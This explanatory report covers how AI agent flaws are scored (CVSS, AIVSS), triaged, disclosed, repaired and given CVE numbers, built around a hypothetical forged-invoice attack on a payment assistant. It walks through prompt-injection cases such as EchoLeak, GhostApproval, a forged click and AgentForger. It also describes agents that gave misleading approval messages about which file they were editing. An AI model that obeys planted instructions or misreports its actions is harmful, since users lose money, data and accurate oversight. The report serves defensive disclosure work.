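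CVSS accounts for attacks that work only sometimes, but versions 3.1 and 4.0 do so in different fields. The Eclipse Foundation explains that in version 3.1, needing several attempts could make an attack "high complexity". Version 4.0 ignores the number of attempts when rating complexity. It has a separate field, attack requirements, for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's full control and may need repeating. FIRST gives the example of a race condition, where success depends on timing, but the wording also fits a forged invoice. The field has only two values, so an attack that works 40% of the time gets the same score as one that works 1% of the time.

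Anyone on the internet can send the assistant an invoice, even without an account or special access. The attack seriously damages the integrity of the assistant and of the bank account it controls, but reveals no secrets and shuts nothing down. The analyst still has to decide whether the attack is reliable and whether the user takes part in it. The scores below use FIRST's method, and readers can check them with NIST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*.

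| How the assistant is used | Attack works every time | Attack works some of the time |
|---|---|---|
| It pays invoices on a schedule | 9.2 (critical) | 8.9 (high) |
| The user asks it to pay each week's invoices | 8.3 (high) | 7.0 (high) |

Asking for the week's invoices to be paid probably counts as "passive" interaction, like opening a web page that someone has tampered with. But an analyst could reasonably disagree, and for the unreliable attack the choice changes the score by nearly two points. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) compares the US standards agency's ratings with those of HiddenLayer, an AI security company. For one vulnerability, they disagreed on four of eight fields, including user interaction. At the Eclipse Foundation, the reporter, the project and the security team often each score a flaw and then discuss it until they agree.

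The score also depends heavily on what the planted text can reach. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do, and found that those with prompt injection had a low average CVSS score of 3.57. Skills that exposed data averaged 1.84, yet a language model judge still rated them suspicious. The paper attributes this to CVSS being unable to capture instructions that lead an agent to send data out. That may be right, but the evidence is a disagreement between two scoring methods, and the judge could be wrong instead.

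FIRST puts monetary losses and the number of customers affected outside the scope of CVSS, which is a more serious gap for a payment agent. An assistant that can pay out $500 may get the same score as one that can pay out $50,000.

### What OWASP's scheme adds

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has designed a scoring scheme for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March. It starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the distance to 10:

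AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors that make an agent more dangerous, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

The invoice assistant might score 1 for acting without approval, for taking instructions in ordinary language and for behaving unpredictably. It might score 0.5 for its tools, its use of context, its memory and how hard its decisions are to trace. It scores 0 for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself, so the total, F, is 5. For the version that pays on a schedule, an attack that works some of the time adds 1.1 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.5, which raises the score from 8.9 to 9.4 (critical). If the developer then makes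 users confirm new account numbers, and has tested that the rule holds, M falls to 0.67 and the score to 6.3 (medium).

Unpredictability lowers an attack's score in CVSS, through the attack requirements field, but raises it in OWASP's scheme, AIVSS. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. CVSS scores this 2.1 and AIVSS scores it 7.1, which is high. Without the point for unpredictability, the AIVSS score would be 6.3, which is medium. An unpredictable agent is harder to defend, so OWASP has a reason to count unpredictability against the agent as a whole. But adding points for it is a poor way to rank individual attacks, because one that seldom works can score higher than one that always does. All ten of OWASP's worked examples also set the CVSS attack requirements field to "none", so nothing in them offsets the increase.

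OWASP describes the 0.67 as a design judgement, pending data from real use, and warns users not to average scores or read much into differences within a severity band. Its advice on repair is more useful than the exact scores. When the agent's own characteristics add far more risk than the underlying flaw, OWASP recommends limiting what the agent can do, since a patch alone won't reduce the risk by much.

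How urgent a flaw looks can depend on the scheme used to rate its severity. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to language-model systems under CVSS 3.1 and under an older, general OWASP method. The OWASP method usually gave the higher rating and labelled six threats critical, while CVSS labelled none critical. A bounty programme that pays by severity should therefore specify which scheme and version it uses.

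CVSS and AIVSS don't help much when no attacker is involved, such as when the assistant pays a price quotation by mistake. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) describes how the bounty platform Intigriti handles problems that don't break security. Intigriti agrees on a table of harms with each customer, based on that customer's worst cases, and recommends also considering how repeatable the problem is. Intigriti sells this service, but the argument is sound, and a payment agent's table could measure harm in dollars.

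The severity rating also helps staff choose which team should handle the report. The forged invoice report could go to the team that trains the model or the team that maintains the payment tool. The payment team can probably block the attack within days, so it should get the report first, with a copy to the training team. Staff can assign a report much more easily if the reporter writes that "the payment tool accepts unconfirmed account numbers" than if the reporter writes that the model is gullible. OpenAI may reward findings outside its safety bounty's listed categories if they show a direct path to user harm and suggest specific repairs.

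### The flood of reports written with AI

Staff must do all this while the number of reports is rising. On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum on flaws discovered with AI, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) mostly concern ordinary software, but the same security teams often handle reports about agents too.

In a live poll, 49% of participants said they worked on receiving and validating reports, and 44% on assigning or publishing CVE identifiers. Many agreed strongly that AI had increased their workload, but participants had mixed views on whether automation had reduced manual work. In written comments, some described at least ten times as many reports as before. They complained of duplicates, false positives and invented evidence, and several said bad reports now look professional. Others said AI helped them reproduce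 flaws and draft records, and a minority had noticed no meaningful change.

The poll recorded the impressions of people who chose to attend, and its organisers called it a beta test. The tenfold increase came from individual comments with no common baseline. There is less hard data. Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security examined how many CVE records organisations had published and found signs of recent growth, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. Published records are also a poor measure of triage work because they leave out every report that staff rejected.

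Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported from conferences in August that GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers so far in 2026, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, which an official there called clearly more than a year earlier. Neither count separates reports written with AI from the rest. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said that most AI reports had been valid since about May, but that the flawed ones had become so convincing that it was often easier to fix the supposed bug than to disprove it. Fixing a bug without confirming it is riskier with an agent, because a hasty filter against a forged invoice that never worked could stop the assistant from paying real ones.

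Speakers at the forum wanted reporters to do more of the checking and to send short reports with a working demonstration, tests and, where possible, a proposed patch. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a tool in development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, then summarises the report for a person to judge. Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a number, and may do better when they assess each field of the CVSS severity score separately. Others called for giving volunteer maintainers money and staff, and for rewarding people who fix flaws as well as those who find them. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion had needed no changes, although people still reviewed them.

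Staff can expose a fabricated software bug in seconds by checking whether the file named in the report exists. A fabricated report of a prompt injection may mention only a real product and a plausible invoice, and disproving it can take dozens of runs. A developer could shift that work to researchers by giving them a sealed copy of the agent, with a fake mailbox and a dummy bank, that logs every attempt. Reports would then include a success count that staff could trust.

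Galinkin warned that attackers can manipulate automated triage. A report of a prompt injection normally includes the text of the attack, and a model sorting the reports would have to read it. The model should therefore not be able to close reports or approve rewards without a person's agreement.

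## Coordinating disclosure and repair among several companies

The person who finds a flaw usually wants to publish it, and coordinated disclosure gives the developer's staff time to confirm and repair it first. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the developer acknowledges the report, ideally within a day or two. They agree on a publication date, the developer fixes the flaw before then, and both sides publish an account of it. If the date passes without a fix, the finder may publish anyway.

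Researchers usually give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, did the most to establish this deadline, but it allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between researchers and software makers since 1988, normally publishes after 45 days.

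### The argument over deadlines

Without a deadline, a developer can leave a private report unanswered indefinitely. Repairs compete with new features for engineers' time, and customers mostly notice the features. Meanwhile, an attacker may find the same flaw. Publication lets users protect themselves, for instance by turning off automatic payments, and lets other developers check their own products. The argument against publishing early is that it gives the method to many attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves. This concern is greater for prompt injection than for most software flaws, because an attacker can copy the injected text without knowing how to program.

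Whether publishing an unrepaired flaw reduces the harm depends largely on how much faster the developer would then fix it. Suppose forged invoices cost the invoice assistant's customers $1,000 a day while only a few thieves know the trick, and would cost them $5,000 a day after publication. If the developer would take another 100 days to fix the flaw in private but only 10 after publication, publishing would cut the loss from $100,000 to $50,000. If publishing only shortened the wait to 60 days, the loss would rise to $300,000. Finders set deadlines to try to get the faster repair without the publicity, but this works only if developers believe the finder will publish.

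A disclosure deadline works less well when nobody knows how to repair the underlying weakness. It won't lead to a model that detects every forged invoice, but it may push the developer to limit what the agent can pay.

### EchoLeak, from report to publication

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how it worked. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed instructions planted in the email. It put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

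Microsoft had defences against each stage of the attack. A filter looked for planted instructions, but missed these because they were worded like a request to a colleague. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but did not recognise links written in one particular format. The employee's software loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch a page from anywhere.

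The security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried and failed to block the attack's routes through each affected application. It had a fix ready by April but delayed it when engineers discovered further vulnerabilities in May. Later that month Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim and Microsoft publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June, and it received a CVE identifier. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 (critical) under CVSS version 3.

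Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used EchoLeak. That is reassuring, since Microsoft had the best view of the traffic, but outsiders can't check the finding. Victims probably wouldn't have complained, because the planted email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it.

Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told reporters that nearly five months was on the "very high side" for such a repair. A 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May at the latest. Microsoft would then have had to release its April fix while related flaws remained unfixed, or let Aim publish a working attack on a product that more than 10,000 businesses used. Aim waited, and no one is known to have lost data as a result.

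The general method behind EchoLeak was already public. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. As with EchoLeak, a planted email made Copilot gather private data and put it in a link, though in the earlier attack the victim had to click the link. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Keeping its details secret therefore protected customers less than if the idea had been entirely new.

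### When several companies share a flaw

The response to EchoLeak was fairly simple to coordinate because Microsoft ran Copilot, the mailboxes and the service that fetched the image. Fixing a flaw in the invoice assistant could be much harder to coordinate. Suppose a small firm built the assistant on another company's model, and the assistant reads mailboxes through a third company's tool and sends money through a payment provider. Suppose one customer has also turned off the step that confirms new account numbers.

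A researcher who redirects that customer's payment could report it to any of them, and each would have a fair reason to pass the report on. The model's developer can't promise that the model will never accept a fake invoice as genuine. The email tool delivered the message accurately, the payment provider received a valid order from an authorised account, and the customer chose the setting. The small firm should get the report first because it can make the payment step safer for everyone who uses the assistant, but the researcher may know only the model's name.

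The same attack may work on rival products. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied planted text that imitates the labels software attaches to data, such as the name of an email's sender. The model treats a stranger's words as coming from someone the user trusts. In an attack on the invoice assistant, a line in a fraudster's email might look like a separate message from the accounts department. The researchers made versions of this attack work on coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on three agents that browse the web.

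All three coding agents read online discussions through tools made by GitHub, so a change to those tools might protect several agents at once. A researcher could easily think only of the agents' makers and overlook the tool supplier.

An attack that works on some companies' agents may not work on all of them. In one version of their attack, Choi and colleagues got browser agents to press a "buy" button when the agents were only trying to read product reviews. This version failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each item on a page a random identifier that an attacker can't predict. Someone therefore has to test each product, and the person who found the flaw may not have the time or an account with every company.

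A company that fixes the flaw quickly wants to tell its customers, but its announcement may help attackers exploit the same flaw in a slower rival's product. If everyone waits for the slowest company, that company effectively decides when the public hears about the flaw. Whoever found the flaw can avoid this by setting one disclosure date for all the companies at the start.

### A shared system for reporting flaws

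In 2025 a group of 34 authors proposed a shared system for these problems. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises its three parts.

The group designed a standard flaw report that names the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists any policies that the behaviour violates. Tags help staff decide what to handle first. For flaws in a model's output, the report should also include statistics on how often the bad output appears. Another company could use such a report to run the same test on its own product.

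The group also wants developers to run reporting programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Finders should be able to report anonymously and stay in contact during the repair, which a plain email address does not allow. The programmes should also offer safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says this should protect finders from account bans as well as lawsuits.

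The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A finder would send it one report, which it would pass to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, application makers, data providers and government agencies. The invoice researcher would then not need to know who supplied the assistant's email tool. The centre would also set publication dates for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

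One objection is that a store of attacks that still work would be worth stealing. Sending reports to more companies also increases the risk of a leak. If each of 20 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The centre could limit this risk by first sending a short notice without the working attack, then giving the details only to companies whose products appear to be affected. It would still have to identify those products, which Longpre and Appel concede is difficult because companies often build models into products without telling the public.

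The proposal's breadth causes another problem. A biased medical model and a forged invoice may both deserve a report, but secrecy helps only with the invoice, because a thief could copy the method. Putting both through the same process could delay publication of the bias for no benefit. The centre would also have to sort through large numbers of AI-written reports, as security teams already do, and it would need money for staff. The CERT Coordination Center already does similar work for software, so extending it might be cheaper than founding a new body.

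Most of the progress since then has been on bounties and legal protection, such as OpenAI's safety bounty and HackerOne's safe harbour. In April 2025 Stanford HAI reported that the group planned to build a prototype website for flaw reports and was discussing a pilot of the centre with partners. But researchers who found shared flaws in 2026 were still contacting the companies directly.

### How companies responded in July 2026

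Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four pieces of research on attacks against agents published in roughly ten days in July 2026. The table compares responses to three findings from that month. The number of days runs from the report to the fix or, if there was no fix, to the last date on which the source gives the product's status.

| Finding | Company | Reported | Outcome | Days |
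|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostApproval | Amazon | 5 March | Fixed 27 May | 83 |
| GhostApproval | Google | 26 February | Fixed 22 May | 85 |
| GhostApproval | Cursor | 27 February | Fixed 5 June | 98 |
| GhostApproval | Cognition (Windsurf) | 2 March | No fix announced by 8 July | 128 |
| GhostApproval | Augment | 14 February | No fix announced by 8 July | 144 |
| GhostApproval | Anthropic | 14 February | Rejected 15 February | – |
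| Forged click | Anthropic | 21 May | Report closed; no fix by 14 July | 54 |
| AgentForger | OpenAI | 4 June | Fixed | 4 or fewer |

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a weakness in six coding agents. An attacker publishes a software project in which what looks like a settings file is a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the user's computer. When the agent edits the settings file, it changes the sensitive file instead, which can give the attacker control of the computer. Programmers have known about the danger of such links for decades. Some agents asked for approval but showed only the harmless file name, while Windsurf changed the file before asking and Augment did not ask at all.

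Anthropic said the attack "falls outside our current threat model" because the user had chosen to trust the project and had then approved the edit. But in Wiz's test, the approval message gave a false file name, even though Claude Code had identified the real file in its reasoning. The user therefore approved the edit without an accurate warning, which weakens Anthropic's answer.

Later versions of Claude Code warn about such links. Anthropic told Wiz in July that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, so the original warning may not have covered this case. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by telling Wiz about the warning when it closed the report.

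Wiz published the flaw well over 90 days after reporting it to the makers of two products that apparently still had no fix. Cognition had taken 113 days to acknowledge the report. Publishing gave thieves an easy method to copy, but it also let Wiz warn users of those products not to open projects from strangers. Cursor had published its own CVE record a month earlier, so waiting longer would probably have done little to protect those users.

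The forged click affected Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The Hacker News (2026) explains that another browser extension could imitate a user's click and start one of nine preset tasks, including ones that read the user's email and calendar. The attacker first needed an extension in the victim's browser with access to Claude's website. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but users could turn off this check with a mode called "Act without asking". Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it 7.7 (high) with the check on and 9.6 (critical) with it off.

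Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report within a day and closed it as part of an older problem that it said was not yet fully fixed. It later marked the older report resolved. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found that the extension still accepted forged clicks. Manifold published less than eight weeks after its report. A finder has little reason to keep a flaw secret once the developer has closed the report, unless the developer says work is continuing and gives a date.

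OpenAI responded much more quickly to AgentForger. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes how one click on a malicious link could create a new agent inside a company. The agent would have the victim's access to email and files, and approval requests would be switched off. OpenAI acknowledged the report within a day and fixed the flaw within four days by removing the part of the web address that carried the attacker's instructions. Zenity waited until 23 July to publish.

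These cases don't rank the companies fairly. Removing one feature of a web address is easier than changing how an agent handles files, and the finders are security companies that choose which disputes to publicise. OpenAI also looks better than Anthropic in an earlier comparison of one attack on six browser agents. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* reports that OpenAI fixed its product and that Anthropic's patch failed, according to the finder, LayerX. Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and three smaller companies never replied. Silence from small companies may be the larger problem, since a finder can at least argue with a developer that rejects a report.

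OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the attack that Choi and colleagues reported, but the maker of Nanobrowser, another browser agent, had not replied when the paper appeared. The weakness lies in how models read data, so there may be no single line of code for the companies to change.

### Choosing a repair

A developer can respond to a report in several ways, and often combines them.

| Repair | How soon it reaches users | What it stops | How variants return |
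|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Often within days on the developer's servers; later if users must update | One route, reliably | By another route |
| Input filter | Often within days | Text that the filter recognises | In different words |
| Retraining | Usually weeks or months | Some attacks of the kinds used in training | As a new kind of deception |
| Narrower permissions | At once if the developer controls them; otherwise when customers act | Any attack that needs the removed permission | When someone restores the permission or adds a tool |
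| Warning in the documentation | At once, for those who read it | Nothing unless users change what they do | The original attack still works |

A small code change on OpenAI's servers protected every customer from AgentForger. Software on users' own computers takes longer to repair. Amazon's fix for GhostApproval installed automatically for most customers, but those whose networks block automatic updates had to install it themselves.

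A code change can also leave part of a flaw open. Before Manifold's report, Anthropic had dealt with a related flaw by limiting outside extensions to nine tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that this restricted the possible requests but not who could make them. Amazon made a broader repair when a researcher found that its business assistant could leak data through links. According to *Trust No AI*, it stopped displaying links altogether. Users lost the convenience of links, but an attacker could not get round the repair by writing the link differently.

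Filters are attractive because a developer can add one without changing the model or the tools. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter by avoiding wording typical of an attack. A stricter filter might have caught it, but would also have blocked more legitimate emails. Filters are most useful as a temporary defense against an attack that thieves are already copying word for word.

Retraining can make many differently worded attacks less likely to succeed at once. It is slow because the developer has to prepare examples, train the model and check that it still does its ordinary work. A firm that uses someone else's model has to wait for the new version and then test its own agent again. Retraining does not fix a flaw outside the model. For example, Manifold tried its forged click with three Claude models, and it worked with all of them.

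Choi and colleagues' results show that some defences stop only a narrow range of attacks. Against the best agent defences they tested, ordinary planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while their forged labels succeeded up to 50% of the time. They conclude that neither filters nor current training methods stop the attack, because both target instructions, and a false sender's name is not an instruction. Random identifiers helped, but only with some data formats. Removing suspicious characters also worked, but greatly reduced usefulness.

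They found that restricting the agent's actions and tracking where its data came from could both stop the attack, if somebody wrote detailed enough rules. For the invoice assistant, "may send payments" is too broad a permission, but "may pay up to $500 to an account this customer has used before" would stop most forged invoices. The drawback is that the user has to deal with each new supplier, and some customers will ask for the limit to be lifted.

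Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker restriction. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Claude's browser agent asked for permission to click but did not say which button. The coding agents explained their actions, but their explanations repeated the attacker's false information. An approval message should therefore use facts from the payment system or the computer's files, not the model's account of its actions.

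Some repairs depend on customers changing their own settings. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that in August researchers presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google gave the flaw in its agent the maximum severity score of 10 and changed what the agent trusts when it runs unattended. All three companies released mitigations, but organisations with similar default settings in their own systems may still be at risk. A developer that cannot change those settings can only warn customers, and should tell them exactly which setting to change.

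In the forged invoice case, the assistant's developer could block all payments to new accounts on the day it confirms the report, and allow them again once engineers have built and tested a confirmation step.

A developer can also withdraw a feature. Claude Dispatch passes tasks from a phone or browser to an agent on a computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how a malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that the underlying weakness will remain because other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

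## Assigning CVE numbers to agent flaws

A fix for software on customers' own computers doesn't protect them until they install it. A large company runs thousands of programs and cannot read every supplier's announcements, so its security team relies on the CVE system. This system gives each flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2026-33017, and a record that other software can read. It works well for agents that customers install, but badly for agents that run on the developer's servers, and worse for weaknesses in the model itself.

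### One vulnerability, from number to patch

CVE-2026-33017 is a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows and agents by dragging blocks around a screen. Although Langflow is an AI product, the flaw is an ordinary software bug. The security company Expel explains that the program ran code for users without checking who they were.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE identifiers, each within a stated scope. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many are software makers that number flaws in their own products. Others are researchers, bounty platforms and national response teams. The identifier lets a defender see that a news story, a supplier's notice and a scanner's warning are all about the same flaw.

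The CNA also publishes a record that names the product and the affected versions. Langflow's maintainers fixed this flaw in version 1.9.0, so a defender can search the company's computers for older copies. Most large companies use a scanner for that search.

A record usually includes a severity score, which helps defenders decide what to fix first, and a weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The class describes the kind of mistake, so developers can look for it in their other products. The US standards agency NIST copies every record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where it has traditionally added missing scores and lists of affected products.

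On 25 March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the Langflow flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The list contains only flaws that attackers have used, so a defender with 200 unrepaired flaws can start with the few on the list. Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products. Its definition of evidence includes published demonstrations and statistical forecasts, so the share that criminals have used may be lower, although unnoticed attacks would raise it.

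The defender then installs version 1.9.0 or later and runs the scanner again. If the scan finds no older copies, that company has closed the flaw.

### Agent flaws that fit

An agent that users install can go through the same steps. CVE-2025-59536 let attackers run commands through Claude Code, and updating to version 1.0.111 fixes it. OpenAI assigned CVE-2026-11326 to a flaw in its Atlas browser. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail*, Atlas gave pages on any OpenAI website access to privileged functions, so an attacker who exploited a bug in the company's forum could see a user's browsing history and open or close tabs. The copy of the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) tells users to upgrade to 1.2025.288.15, the first safe version.

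Vulnerability scanners still lack tests for some known agent flaws. Expel checked whether three large scanner makers had published tests for the most important flaws in products including Langflow and Claude. They covered all six Langflow flaws, but for three Claude flaws they had published tests in only four of nine cases, counting each flaw once per maker. A company that relies on its scanner could keep an old version of Claude Code for months without a warning.

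Prompt injection has its own weakness class, CWE-1427. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, defines it as building prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model confuse that data with the developer's instructions. *CWE 1427*, from Luxembourg's computer security response centre CIRCL, lists it as a type of command injection, an old kind of bug in which a program runs untrusted text as a command. This comparison is a little optimistic because a language model cannot keep commands and data apart as ordinary software can.

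By mid-October 2026, GCVE listed 19 CVEs in this class. GitLab, which hosts software projects, published one on 13 October for a flaw that let a logged-in user insert text into an agent's instructions and possibly make the agent run commands in someone else's name. A GitLab employee found the flaw, and the record lists three fixed versions. Amazon's record, from August, describes a flaw in a set of ready-made tools for agents. One tool was supposed to ask for a person's consent before running code, but a crafted prompt could use another tool to pass it a setting that turned off the consent request. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5.

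These records give defenders enough information to patch a flaw, but often not enough to test other products for it. Another page of CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists an older prompt injection flaw that a researcher reported through GitLab's bug bounty. Both links to the technical details require special permission. A competitor's security team can see which GitLab versions were vulnerable, but it can't see what text to try on its own agent.

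A CVE record can also come out before a patch does. On 15 October the security company VulnCheck published one for MoviePilot, an open-source media program that includes an agent. Text planted in a web page or a download description could make the agent run commands on the user's computer, and the agent could mark a dangerous command as confirmed without asking anyone. The record lists every version up to 3.1.5 as affected and no version as fixed. Until a fix appears, a defender can turn the agent off or restrict what it reads.

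The 19 records are a poor measure of how common prompt injection is. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* advises CNAs to use CWE-1427 only when the mistake is in how the software builds its prompts, and to consider another class if, for example, the main problem is that a prompt contains sensitive information. CNAs may therefore have filed other prompt injection flaws under other classes.

### Agents with no version to check

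Most people use ChatGPT and similar agents through a website, where everyone gets the current version and the developer can change it without telling anyone. OpenAI generally assigns a CVE number to a flaw in software it distributes, but not to a problem on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). Under this policy, AgentForger, which OpenAI fixed by changing how its service handled a web address, would not normally get a CVE number.

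The obvious reason for such a policy is that users have nothing to install, but they may still need to act. If the invoice assistant's developer fixes the forged invoice flaw on its servers on 9 June, customers should check every payment made to a new account since 1 March. They won't know to do this unless the developer tells them. Microsoft did publish a CVE for EchoLeak, which it also fixed on its servers.

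CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* shows two records for products that OpenAI hosts. One, from July 2025, describes a fake full-screen page that could trick people using Operator, an early browser agent, into typing their passwords. The other lists the affected version of ChatGPT as "through 2025-03-30". That date is useless for patching, because nobody can still be running that version, but it helps customers decide which old logs to check. For a hosted agent, start and end dates would be more useful than any version number.

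### Weaknesses in the model

Suppose a forged invoice fools one model on 40% of runs and its successor on 15%. Both models have the weakness, so there is no fixed version to list in a CVE record.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, advise against treating a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability. A filter for planted instructions is such a defence, and so, arguably, is a model's training to ignore them. Without this rule, every rewording of the same planted instruction could receive its own CVE number. The rule makes an exception for defences that are fundamentally ineffective. A researcher could argue that the exception covers a filter that any politely worded email can get past, and the CNA would have to use its judgement.

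It is also unclear how many vulnerabilities such a weakness counts as. The programme wants one record for each vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), board members generally agreed in August to reinforce this after a CNA grouped several into one record. CNAs should consider whether the problems can be fixed separately. If one invoice fools 20 assistants built on the same model, and the developer can fix them all by retraining the model, there seems to be one vulnerability. If each firm has to add its own confirmation step, there seem to be 20. Both answers are reasonable, and the CNA may have to choose before anyone has fixed anything.

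### Dangerous combinations

Under the rules, CNAs should usually treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, but not a well-documented change that an authorised user makes. The flaw could get a number if the invoice assistant came with its confirmation step turned off, but probably not if a customer had turned that step off.

This distinction is fair when one company makes the whole product, but it doesn't help a customer who connects one company's mailbox tool to another's payment tool and keeps the default settings. Each tool works as documented and the danger comes from using them together, but a CVE record has to name a product.

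In practice, a CNA picks one product to record the flaw against. Context7 supplies coding agents with documentation about the software they are using. Attackers could plant instructions in Context7 that made other companies' agents steal passwords and delete files. VulnCheck recorded the flaw against Context7, which seems right, since Context7 passed on the text without cleaning it. But someone who searched only for flaws in their own coding agent would miss the record. It appeared on 18 August, more than five months after the flaw became public.

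### The two kinds of flaw compared

The table compares the Langflow flaw with a forged invoice that works against a hosted payment assistant.

| | Langflow flaw | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | The same request should work on any unpatched copy | The attack may work on 8 runs out of 20, and only with some mailboxes |
| Affected version | Versions before 1.9.0 | None that the customer can see |
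| Responsible party | Langflow's maintainers | The assistant's developer, the model's developer, a tool supplier or the customer |
| Patch | One new release | A confirmation step, and perhaps a retrained model later |
| User action | Upgrade | Check past payments and confirm new accounts |
| Proof of closure | The version number | A code test for the confirmation step; many repeated runs for the model |

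The last row matters most to customers. A company that uses Langflow can check the version number itself, but the assistant's customers have to trust the developer, and do so again whenever it changes the model. The developer could help by testing each new model on the same set of forged invoices and publishing the results, with the number of runs and the date.

How well the forged invoice flaw fits the CVE system depends largely on how the CNA describes it. "The model believes forged invoices" has no affected version or patch, while "The payment tool accepts unconfirmed account numbers before version 2.4" has both, and a customer could check it. But the second description omits the model's tendency to accept forged invoices as real, which other developers would want to know about.

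### Whether AI flaws need their own catalogue

In what Piao and colleagues call the outcome-oriented view, only the result of an attack matters. If a stranger can make a system leak private data, the system has a vulnerability, whether the stranger attacked a database or a language model. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability supports this view because it covers any weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. On the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE, board members discussed how the rules for assigning CVE numbers are technology neutral and apply to cloud services and AI.

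The CVE Program's working group on AI told the program's board in October 2025 that most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves (*CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The group had drafted a playbook to clarify when such flaws should get a CVE number. The GitLab and Amazon records fit this pattern, since in both cases engineers could fix the code around the model.

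One reason for a separate catalogue is that a model learns its rules from data, so nobody can look up the faulty line as they could in software written by programmers. Zafran, a security company, argues that AI-specific problems take longer to fix because they have no identifiers like CVEs. It mentions the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which sorts AI failures by the stage of development at which they occur. A separate catalogue could record how often an attack works, under what conditions and on which models. It could also include failures that no attacker caused, such as an agent paying a price quotation by mistake. The CVE rules exclude those because they have no security impact, and OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks and a model's false statements.

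Zafran's argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because an identifier speeds up repairs mainly by helping people find and install a patch, and a numbered weakness in a model would still have no patch. Security teams would also have to watch a second list, even though their scanners already miss agent flaws on the first. The better reason for a new catalogue is to help developers test their own products. Someone building another invoice assistant could rerun a recorded attack on it, even if the attack had no fix.

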